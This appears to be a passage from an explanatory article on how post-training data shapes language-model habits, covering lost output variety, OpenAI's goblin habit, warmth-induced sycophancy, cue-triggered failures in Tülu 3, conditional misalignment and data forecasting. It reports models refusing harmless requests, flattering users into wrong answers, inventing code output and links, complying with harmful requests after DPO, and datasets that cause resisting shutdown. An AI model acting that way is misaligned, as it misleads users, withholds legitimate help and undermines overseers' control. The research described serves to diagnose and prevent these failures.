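Favourite words are one sign of a broader loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured it by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and calculating how far apart their meanings were, using numerical representations of the text. They averaged the results over 15 tasks and compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B. The table shows each stage's effect as a share of the base model's variety:

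| Stage | Reasoning version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| RL | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

The same methods had different effects in the two versions, so the data probably matter too. In SFT, the reasoning version learned from two teachers, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. The Instruct version's SFT started from the reasoning version's SFT model and raised variety from 38 to 62 percent of the base model's level. The two SFT datasets differed in more than their number of sources, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having more teachers.

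*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that SFT does not inherently narrow a model's output. Some models began with less variety than the target data and others with more, and fine-tuning could move both toward the target, as frequency matching predicts.

Preference training is more likely to reduce variety, partly because of raters' tastes. The same paper describes earlier research in which annotators favoured responses that a base model already considered likely, even between equally correct ones. Suppose this adds α ln π₀(y) to the reward for response y, where π₀(y) is its old probability and α is the strength of the preference. Putting that into the earlier formula for the best policy gives

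π(y) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) / Z

If α equals β, the exponent is 2. A response that had a 60 percent chance against one alternative would then have a 69 percent chance, as it would if sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the effect, because the reward model would be reproducing a real preference.

Some of the variety that models lose in post-training consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38 percent of the drop in variety remained on one coding test and 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

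The loss of variety is clearer in fiction because a story has no single right answer. The reasoning version's stories became more alike in meaning (the measure of variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20), even though their vocabulary became more varied (a separate measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80). An AI judge still preferred them to the base model's stories over 97 percent of the time, but it compared only two stories at a time, so its preferences didn't reflect how similar a set of 16 was.

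Character names make the repetition easy to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

chance of a match = sum of c(c − 1) over all names / N(N − 1)

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. Across 20 models, the average was 7.3 percent under ordinary prompting. A writer who used only 14 names, all equally often, would produce about the same figure. When the researchers banned the most common names, such as Elara and Elias, other names began to recur in their place, so the repetition doesn't depend on a particular set of names.

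According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno linked recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a similar habit in the company's own models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

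Mentions of "goblin" increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, so the average response with it contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

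The instructions explained part of this, since a playful writer might well mention a goblin. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.

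That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but other responses changed too. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same factor with and without the instructions. This is compatible with the 78-fold difference. If mentions rose from 10 to 50 per thousand responses with the instructions and from 0.1 to 0.5 without them, both rates would have grown fivefold and the Nerdy rate would still be 100 times as high.

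OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful responses, some of which contain creature words, so the model writes such words more often in RL. Developers then reuse some of its responses as SFT data, which makes the model use these words even more. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found unusual numbers of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most references to frogs were legitimate.

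Some parts of this account rest on direct measurements and others on inference:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Measured in OpenAI's audit |
| Mentions rose both with and without the Nerdy instructions | Measured during training |
| Nerdy training caused the rise in other responses | Inferred from the similar increases |
| GPT-5.5's SFT data contained creature words | Found by search, with no count published |
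| Those words came from rewarded responses and strengthened the habit | Inferred |

A direct test would be to retrain a model without the Nerdy reward, or without the creature words in its SFT data, and compare the results. OpenAI reports no such experiment. Another reward that favoured creature words everywhere could also have made both rates rise together.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the instructions that had first encouraged it. OpenAI then told the model in Codex to avoid the subject. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came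 Back to Haunt Us’*, the ban covered all animals and creatures unless they were clearly relevant, and it appeared twice in the prompt.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how such a habit spreads in two small open models. They used SFT to teach the models to include the word "goblin" under one system prompt, then measured how much less often it appeared under other prompts. The gap was 10 to 17 percentage points when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" and 62 points when it described a playful mentor. Across many prompts, habits spread further when the training prompt put the model closer to its default state.

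This result suggests that Nerdy training alone might have had a limited effect on other responses, while creature words in ordinary SFT data could have spread widely. That makes the feedback loop more plausible. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's reward acted through RL and OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied the creature words in its SFT data.

### Warmth and accuracy

A stray mention of goblins is mostly harmless, but a change of tone can affect whether answers are true. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses. They had GPT-4o rewrite each response in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts unchanged. The full instructions appear in the study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be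 warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, and include writing in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend.

Ibrahim and colleagues used the rewritten conversations to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They then compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions:

| Questions | Average increase in error rate, in percentage points |
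|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 points when the message also expressed an emotion. These averages are near or below the bottom of the 10-to-30-point range in the paper's abstract.

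Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates changed by between +3 and −13 points. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter than the original models', but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

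Mistakes introduced by the rewriting are an unlikely explanation. According to the preprint, the cold responses were the warm ones with the warmth removed, so factual errors in the warm data would probably be in the cold data too.

It is harder to tell whether the warm tone caused the errors. GPT-4o did the rewriting under instructions to validate users' feelings and offer reassurance, and a model could extend that validation from feelings to beliefs. One example in the preprint suggests something like this. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral Small responded as if it were conceding an argument, although the question contained no claim to concede. It apologized for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were "absolutely right" and wrongly named John Swinney, who became leader later that year.

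The models may also have linked warmth with agreement before this training. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften or withhold unwelcome truths to protect a relationship, so warm human writing may do this more often. When they instructed three original models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, accuracy often fell too, though by a smaller amount and less consistently. These models had not trained on the rewritten conversations, so those conversations can't have created the link.

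Accuracy also fell on trivia questions where the user had suggested no answer, so agreement with the user can't explain all the errors. The comparison with cold responses doesn't show whether the friendly tone is responsible, because those responses also lacked reassurance and validation. Training on warm responses that plainly correct the user would help separate the effects of tone from those of the other traits. If those models stayed accurate, the errors would be due to what usually accompanies warmth rather than to the friendly wording.

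## When a behaviour attaches to the wrong feature of a prompt

Some habits spread to almost everything a model writes, while others appear only with certain prompts. Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each with its own prompt wording and kind of response. A model can learn to choose a kind of response based on the prompt's wording rather than what the prompt asks for. It may then give a response that would suit a different prompt, such as a program in reply to a formally worded question about language.

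### Separate collections with separate wording

Tülu 3 is the best-documented case because its training data are public. Its technical report, *Tulu 3* (2024), lists 939,344 SFT prompts from 19 collections, which range from 240 to 149,960 prompts. The developers first built a separate mixture for each skill, keeping whatever scored best on that skill and ignoring the other tests. They then combined the mixtures and adjusted the result until the weaker skills improved. Good scores on those tests wouldn't show whether the model had tied a behaviour to one collection's wording.

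The word "elucidate", mentioned earlier, appears roughly 2,000 times, and 85 percent of those occurrences are in a coding collection that supplies only 11 percent of the prompts. A model can therefore lower its loss by making code more likely after such words. *idSCD* (2026) proposes using similar associations between keywords and labels to infer which datasets a model was trained on.

Models can also learn to rely on sentence structure. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples of simple facts, using a different sentence pattern (a sequence of parts of speech) for each subject area. The 13-billion-parameter chat version completed 94 percent of the facts correctly in their own area's pattern, but 40 percent in another area's pattern. When key words were replaced with their opposites and the pattern stayed the same,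 accuracy was still 93 percent. Random words in the same pattern cut accuracy to 13 percent, so the pattern alone wasn't enough.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for this effect in models with ordinary training. After they replaced some of the words with synonyms, OLMo 2 7B scored 85 percent at judging the sentiment of short texts with familiar patterns and 48 percent with others. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, which guarantees part of the gap, so the fine-tuning experiment is better evidence.

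### When a behaviour spreads and when it follows a cue

A trait that every training example shares can spread to all prompts. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how people select data, which ties the task to an incidental trait. If no example has one without the other, the model cannot separate them, so training makes the trait more likely on every prompt, including those on subjects the data never covered. For example, fine-tuning on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit moved a model's answers to the right on unrelated political topics.

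The result can differ when only some of the examples have the trait and something in their prompts marks them out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed code containing hidden security flaws with ordinary conversations. Training on the flawed code alone makes GPT-4o misbehave on many unrelated questions. After training on the mixtures, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard test questions, even when flawed code made up 90 percent of the data. But when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on 20 percent flawed code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time.

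Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on a set in which the 20 percent of recipes that used fish also contained a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7 percent of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, but to none about being bored on a road trip. A test using only ordinary prompts would have missed the behaviour in both experiments.

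### Searching for misplaced behaviours

Murray and colleagues call the general problem "chunky post-training", after the separate chunks of data that make up a post-training set. They built a search tool, SURF, that looks for misplaced behaviours using only a model's responses. The search starts from a written description of the failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and then repeats four steps:

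1. The tool picks up to five features, such as "The query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. Each round usually produces 360 prompts.
2. The target model answers the prompts, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
3. The tool keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far. It gives each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
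4. The next round picks features in proportion to their weights.

Suppose one feature appears in two kept prompts, with scores of 90 and 80, and another appears in a single prompt with a score of 60. Their weights are 170 and 60, so the next round uses the first feature almost three times as often as the second.

Murray and colleagues ran the search on Tülu 3 and six commercial models from late 2025. The table shows the share of the 75 final prompts for each model and behaviour that produced a failure:

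| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
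| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |

These are failure rates among prompts that the search selected because they made the model fail. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel for 5 to 15 rounds each, so 75 final prompts would come from roughly 27,000 to 81,000 candidates. The 100 percent for Sonnet 4.5 means that all 75 final prompts were harmless requests that the model refused. This figure doesn't measure how often the model refuses in everyday use. Measuring that requires the kind of test described in the section on refusal.

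The figures are also a poor way to rank the models. A low figure could mean that a model rarely fails or that the search missed its failures, and Murray and colleagues mention both possibilities for mathematics. The features came from Tülu 3's SFT prompts, which may have helped the search find that model's weaknesses.

The failures were repeatable, however. In nine of the experiments, Murray and colleagues made 20 reworded versions of each of the top 45 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

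Some cues are hard to describe even when the failure is reliable. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues then tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each:

| Question | Answers that began by rejecting the sum |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5 equal 7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
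| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

They found no clear rule that separated the wordings. The model could evidently do the sum, since its rejections included the right answer.

Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models but did not eliminate them. Part of the improvement may come from the prompts' descriptions of how the model should behave. But almost any extra text may also help, because it makes the prompt less like the short training examples. When Murray and colleagues put earlier exchanges before a question that Tülu 3 tended to answer wrongly, the error became less common, even when those exchanges were examples of the error.

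### Tracing a behaviour to a collection

People don't reliably notice these links by reading the data. In Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues' *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), machine-learning researchers identified a dataset's side effect in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

Murray and colleagues therefore built a second tool, TURF, which requires access to the training data. First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response. TURF then groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.

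To trace a failure, one model writes descriptions of the faulty response without knowing what was wrong with it. Another picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure. For each of these, the tool finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses and counts how often each feature appears in the prompts for those responses. The suspected trigger is whichever feature of the failing prompt has the highest count.

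One failing prompt was a request to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or less and without code. The model gave a long answer with code. Of the 1,000 matches, 847 came from prompts that mentioned a programming concept, 312 from prompts that mentioned Python and 3 from prompts in Korean. The model apparently responded to the programming concept and ignored the instruction.

The count does not adjust for how common a feature is in the whole dataset. A feature found in 80 percent of all prompts would appear in about 800 of the 1,000 matches even if it had nothing to do with the behaviour. TURF is therefore more useful for finding possible causes than for proving them.

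### What Tülu 3 learned from its collections

When Tülu 3 answered formally worded prompts with unrequested code, TURF attributed 831 of the 1,000 matches to formal and elaborate vocabulary, such as "elucidate".

A notation can have the same effect. NuminaMath-TIR, one of Tülu 3's mathematics collections, makes up 6.8 percent of the SFT data. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23 percent of its prompts but in only 0.07 percent of those in the other mathematics collections. Given the collections' sizes, this means that about 99 percent of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX come from NuminaMath-TIR. The solution uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in 65 percent of that collection's responses. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these solutions it may invent the program's output.

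Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from another mathematics dataset without changing their content. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50 percent, and its accuracy fell because the outputs it invented for the SymPy code were often wrong.

The layout of a question can also change how much reasoning the model writes. Tülu 3's training data include data-extraction tasks that contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and have short answers like "YES" or "No". Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 logic questions this layout but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70 percent shorter on average, often a single word with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. The length and accuracy of responses from Qwen2 7B, the comparison model, changed little, so the layout hadn't simply made the questions harder. A benchmark score can therefore partly measure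 whether the questions resemble a particular training dataset.

A model can attach a behaviour to the wrong feature after training on very few examples. About 220 examples, or 0.02 percent of the SFT data, teach Tülu 3 that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) created it, and the model sometimes says that Ai2 created other companies' models too. These may be nearly the only examples in the data about who made an AI model. Tülu 3's developers had filtered out responses containing information about models or their developers, which probably also removed examples that credited other models to their real makers.

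Murray and colleagues also found several training examples in which the assistant declined to give technical details about the iPhone 13. The finished model refused a wide range of harmless questions about the phone, although it came out two years before the end of the base model's training data. The examples may have been meant to teach caution about confidential information, but the product's name was an easier feature to learn.

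Some failures come from plainly bad examples. In one example, a parent asks how to encourage a child to read, and the response is a short story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". The data contains many such examples, and Tülu 3 answered similar simple questions in a literary style about 8 percent of the time. A reviewer could catch these examples by reading them one at a time, whereas each LaTeX problem or data-extraction task looks fine on its own.

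### Testing causes by changing the examples

Murray and colleagues tested two of these associations by changing the data and retraining. In one, Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct". The pattern occurs in more than 100,000 training examples, and the phrase follows 93 percent of prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) independently found a link between mathematics prompts and this phrase in a sample of 10,000 examples, without searching for any particular phrase.

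When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from the training responses, the model never used it, so the phrase did not come from pretraining. Changing the share of training examples with the phrase changed how often the model wrote it, as frequency matching predicts for a conditional rate.

The other test concerned a more serious error. CoCoNot, a collection of about 11,000 prompts, teaches Tülu 3 not to accept false premises or comply with requests it shouldn't satisfy. About 250 of its examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correctly reject the premise. But the finished model also rejected true premises in questions of the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

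The 250 examples fit two rules equally well. A model could reject a claim because it is false, or reject the claim in every question that begins "When did" and names an inventor. Adding 250 questions that contain true claims and get normal answers would separate the rules, because a model could then lower its loss much further by using its knowledge of inventors than by using only the form of the question.

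Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of rejected false claims and accepted true claims about inventors. Removing rejections or adding acceptances made the models less likely to reject true claims, and in every case they still rejected more than 90 percent of false ones. Leaving out the rest of the CoCoNot dataset also made the models reject fewer true claims, so the examples about inventors were only part of the cause.

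This is strong evidence that the examples caused the error, because the researchers varied them directly. The evidence for the other Tülu 3 cases is less complete. Murray and colleagues showed that adding LaTeX or a data-extraction layout changes the model's behaviour, but they did not retrain the model without the collections they suspected of causing this.

### What later training does to these habits

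Murray and colleagues measured three behaviours in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after RL. The model tended to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian than in English, to write code without any introduction when the prompt contained "Write a Python function", and to change the style of its solution when a mathematics problem had a long framing around it.

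Later training unpredictably strengthened these habits in some cases and weakened them in others, but it eliminated none of them. The tendency to invent SymPy output after LaTeX survived even RL on mathematics, although that training rewards only correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter version showed the most consistent effects, but the 70-billion and 405-billion versions had clearly learned the same associations from the same SFT data.

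Preference training can also create a new association. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes one in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests whether or not they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. After DPO, it complied much more often when the request included such an instruction, but still refused without one.

Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, traced the change to preference pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Many of those requests included detailed instructions about tone and format. Removing those pairs and repeating DPO substantially reduced the behaviour, so the preference data were at least partly responsible.

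RL can produce an even sharper split in an artificial setting. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a model that was given the same questions with one of two formatting tags. After RL on questions with one tag, the model's performance on the same questions with the other tag fell to zero. The paper presents this setup as a deliberately simple construction that may not resemble natural failures. The result shows that RL can reinforce a dependence on format, but not how often this happens.

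Murray and colleagues did not repeat RL after changing the SFT data, so the effect of their changes on a fully trained Tülu 3 is unknown. They traced behaviours only to SFT examples and tested only single prompts, not longer conversations. They had no access to the training data for Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok, so they could not confirm what caused the similar-looking failures in those models.

### Planted features under SFT, DPO and KTO

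Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared how misleading patterns in training data affect models trained with SFT, DPO and KTO. KTO trains a model on responses marked individually as good or bad. The researchers planted a pattern in either 10 or 90 percent of the training data and trained three Llama chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

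In some datasets, correct answers contained an irrelevant word or date that incorrect answers lacked. Others covered too narrow a range, for example only mathematics problems with answers from 1 to 5. The table shows average accuracy on a broader set of questions, with 10 percent planted data before the arrow and 90 percent after it:

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
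| Mathematics, irrelevant word | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions about a document, irrelevant word | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Questions about a document, irrelevant date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions about a document, answer never near the start | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
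| Questions about a document, "no answer" as the response | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| Following instructions, three-word vocabulary | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

In two other instruction-following tests, accuracy was too low for a useful comparison.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO resist the planted patterns better in mathematics, and that SFT does so in most questions about documents. The accuracies support this ranking of the methods on each task. But the gaps were already present with 10 percent planted data, and the study made no comparison with clean data, so the gaps may have little to do with the planted patterns.

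The change from 10 to 90 percent is a better measure of resistance. By that measure, DPO was the most stable, losing no more than about 3 percentage points on any task. SFT lost 36 points when most of the training responses were "no answer", as you would expect from a method that copies the frequencies in its data. But irrelevant words and dates hardly affected any method's accuracy.

DPO's stability may partly reflect lighter training. The SFT runs made three passes through the data at almost seven times DPO's learning rate, while DPO made one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DPO would resist a misleading pattern better than SFT after an equal amount of learning.

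Most of the planted patterns were also in the responses, so the experiment is weaker evidence about cues in prompts, such as LaTeX or formal vocabulary. Because Shuieh and colleagues scored only accuracy, a model that learned to add an irrelevant date to every correct answer would have appeared unaffected.

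## Predicting the lessons from the data

Developers usually discover unintended habits by testing a model after training. Several groups have tried to predict these habits from the data instead. Their predictions work best for properties that separate chosen from rejected responses throughout a dataset, and less well for behaviours that appear with only a few kinds of prompt. Models can also pick up some traits from data in which no reader would notice them.

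### What simple counts show

A short program can count the words, refusal phrases, headings and emoji in every response. For SFT data, these counts roughly predict the same features in the trained model's responses. For preference data, comparing the counts for chosen and rejected responses gives the likely direction of a change but not its size, as the growth in answer length under DPO showed.

A developer also has to decide what to count, and might search for apologies but never think to look for invented web links. Overall counts miss preferences that differ between topics.

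### Comparing the features of chosen and rejected responses

Bhalla and colleagues replace hand-picked counts with features that a model already uses to represent text. They find these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active on any piece of text. One feature might respond to apologies and another to scripture. The method has five steps:

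1. Run the autoencoder on every chosen and rejected response and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, because a single behaviour often shows up as several narrow features.
3. Group the preference pairs by topic, using the features of both responses and ignoring which one was chosen.
4. Score each feature in each pair as +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise. Average the scores over each group of features.
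5. For each topic, subtract the average score in all other pairs from the average score within the topic. Rank the differences, and discard any whose sign changes between two halves of the data.

The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer and so activate more features everywhere. Here is an invented example with one refusal feature and 1,000 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Active only in chosen | Active only in rejected | Average score |
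|---|---|---|---|---|
| About illegal drugs | 100 | 20 | 50 | −0.30 |
| All others | 900 | 135 | 90 | +0.05 |
| Whole set | 1,000 | 155 | 140 | +0.015 |

Over the whole set, the labels slightly favour refusal (+0.05), but in the pairs about drugs they clearly disfavour it (−0.30). The method ranks this topic by the difference, −0.30 − 0.05 = −0.35, and predicts that preference training will make the model less likely to refuse requests about drugs.

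The method can also start from prompts. It groups prompts with similar features, then measures which response features the labels favour for each group.

Bhalla and colleagues tested both versions on Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the SFT set and then on the preference pairs, and compared the features of its responses before and after DPO. Forecasts that started from responses accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9), compared with 58 percent for those that started from prompts. Many groups of prompts each made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

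A high R² shows that larger predicted changes went with larger observed ones, but not that the model changed by the predicted amount. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the result is weaker evidence about requests unlike those in the training data.

### What the Dolci forecasts found

The method found pairs in Dolci whose chosen responses complied with unsafe requests, which suggested that DPO would weaken refusal. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, DPO reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, including harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The forecast was right about the direction, but the models had become more compliant in general, which is partly an improvement.

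Starting from prompts revealed narrower problems. Some pairs favoured flattering responses to speculative physics questions, and others favoured fan fiction with questionable content, links on sensitive topics, or knowledge of which benchmark a question came from. All four behaviours increased after DPO, and most of the links the model added were invented. Bhalla and colleagues picked these cases as some of the most striking, so they don't show how often a highly ranked forecast is wrong.

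### Forecasts from trait directions

Another approach starts with a trait that a developer is worried about. *Persona Vectors* (2025), the work on which Goodfire based its own tracing method, represents a trait as a direction in a model's activations:

v = average activation on responses with the trait − average activation on responses without it

To forecast the effect of an SFT set, researchers compare its responses with those the model would write itself:

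score = average of (activation on the training response − activation on the model's own response) · v

The dot product is large when the difference points the same way as v. A positive score suggests that training will strengthen the trait. The score has no natural unit, so researchers need results from other datasets to convert it into an expected amount of change in the trait.

The directions seem stable enough for this purpose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions found early in pretraining could still steer the post-trained Olmo 3 7B.

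A 2026 study used similar directions in Olmo 3 7B and other models to forecast changes in 265 values, such as luxury and trauma responsiveness. The predicted and actual rankings of the changes usually correlated positively. But many of the values rose and fell together with refusal, so much of the success may have come from predicting refusal. The forecasts failed for some stages of Olmo 3's own SFT.

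They also failed for preference data meant to make a model harmless. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, which suggested that training would make the model safer. But the chosen responses were less safe than what the model would have written itself, and training made it less safe. Any forecast that compares only chosen and rejected responses can be wrong in this way.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate training directly. They averaged an untrained model's activations over the training examples, added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered test questions, and recorded its answers. Their datasets contained no visible reference to the preference that each one was designed to instil. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named the target as its favourite:

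| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for the panda and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Neither searching for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to read the data predicted any of the preferences. The simulation took 449 seconds of computing time for the panda data, compared with 2,519 for training.

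Even the close forecasts benefited from hindsight. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but a developer who hasn't trained the model can't know which multiple is best. The developer would also need to know in advance to ask about pandas.

### Forecasts from reading the data

Language models can read far more training data than people can, but they don't automatically forecast its effects well. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether a dataset would make a particular model more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in some other way. Leading models that answered directly had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

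Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the task. An AI agent inspected each dataset and wrote a report on its harmful patterns. A model then rated how consistently the data encouraged the failure being predicted and how broadly they encouraged bad behaviour of any kind. A simple formula combined these ratings with how common the failure had been in other training runs and how often the model to be trained already showed it. The AUROC was 0.80 on new datasets and stronger models.

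The formula's forecasts were also useful as probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. About 22 percent of the test cases led to the failure, so always forecasting 22 percent would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The formula scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases almost as well as the formula but scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

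The formula relied almost entirely on one of the two ratings, the one for breadth. This suggests it is better at identifying generally harmful data than at matching a dataset to a particular failure. The test covered only SFT on about 1,000 examples and measured failures with multiple-choice questions rather than open conversation.

Ordinary-looking data are harder to judge. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same 64 datasets on which machine-learning researchers barely beat chance. In 86 percent of trials, the model named a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets happened to cause. In 57 percent of trials, it named the behaviour that the dataset was built to produce, compared with 21 percent for the researchers and 12.5 percent for guessing.

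These datasets came from an automated search for side effects that readers would miss, so the accuracy figures don't apply to typical post-training data. One set of everyday questions, for example, made a model respond to criticism with repetitive apologies.

Ye and colleagues found 6,575 such datasets by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72 percent of them had the intended side effect on all five other models tested. A side effect that appears in many models must come largely from the data, which is encouraging for forecasting. But the share fell to 53 percent among datasets whose side effects all three AI readers failed to predict, so the effects that were hardest to predict depended more on the model.

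### Tracing a habit back to its examples

After a habit appears, developers can look for the examples behind it. Goodfire did this for the habit described earlier, in which OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. Goodfire used 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. For each prompt, it subtracted the activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a single direction.

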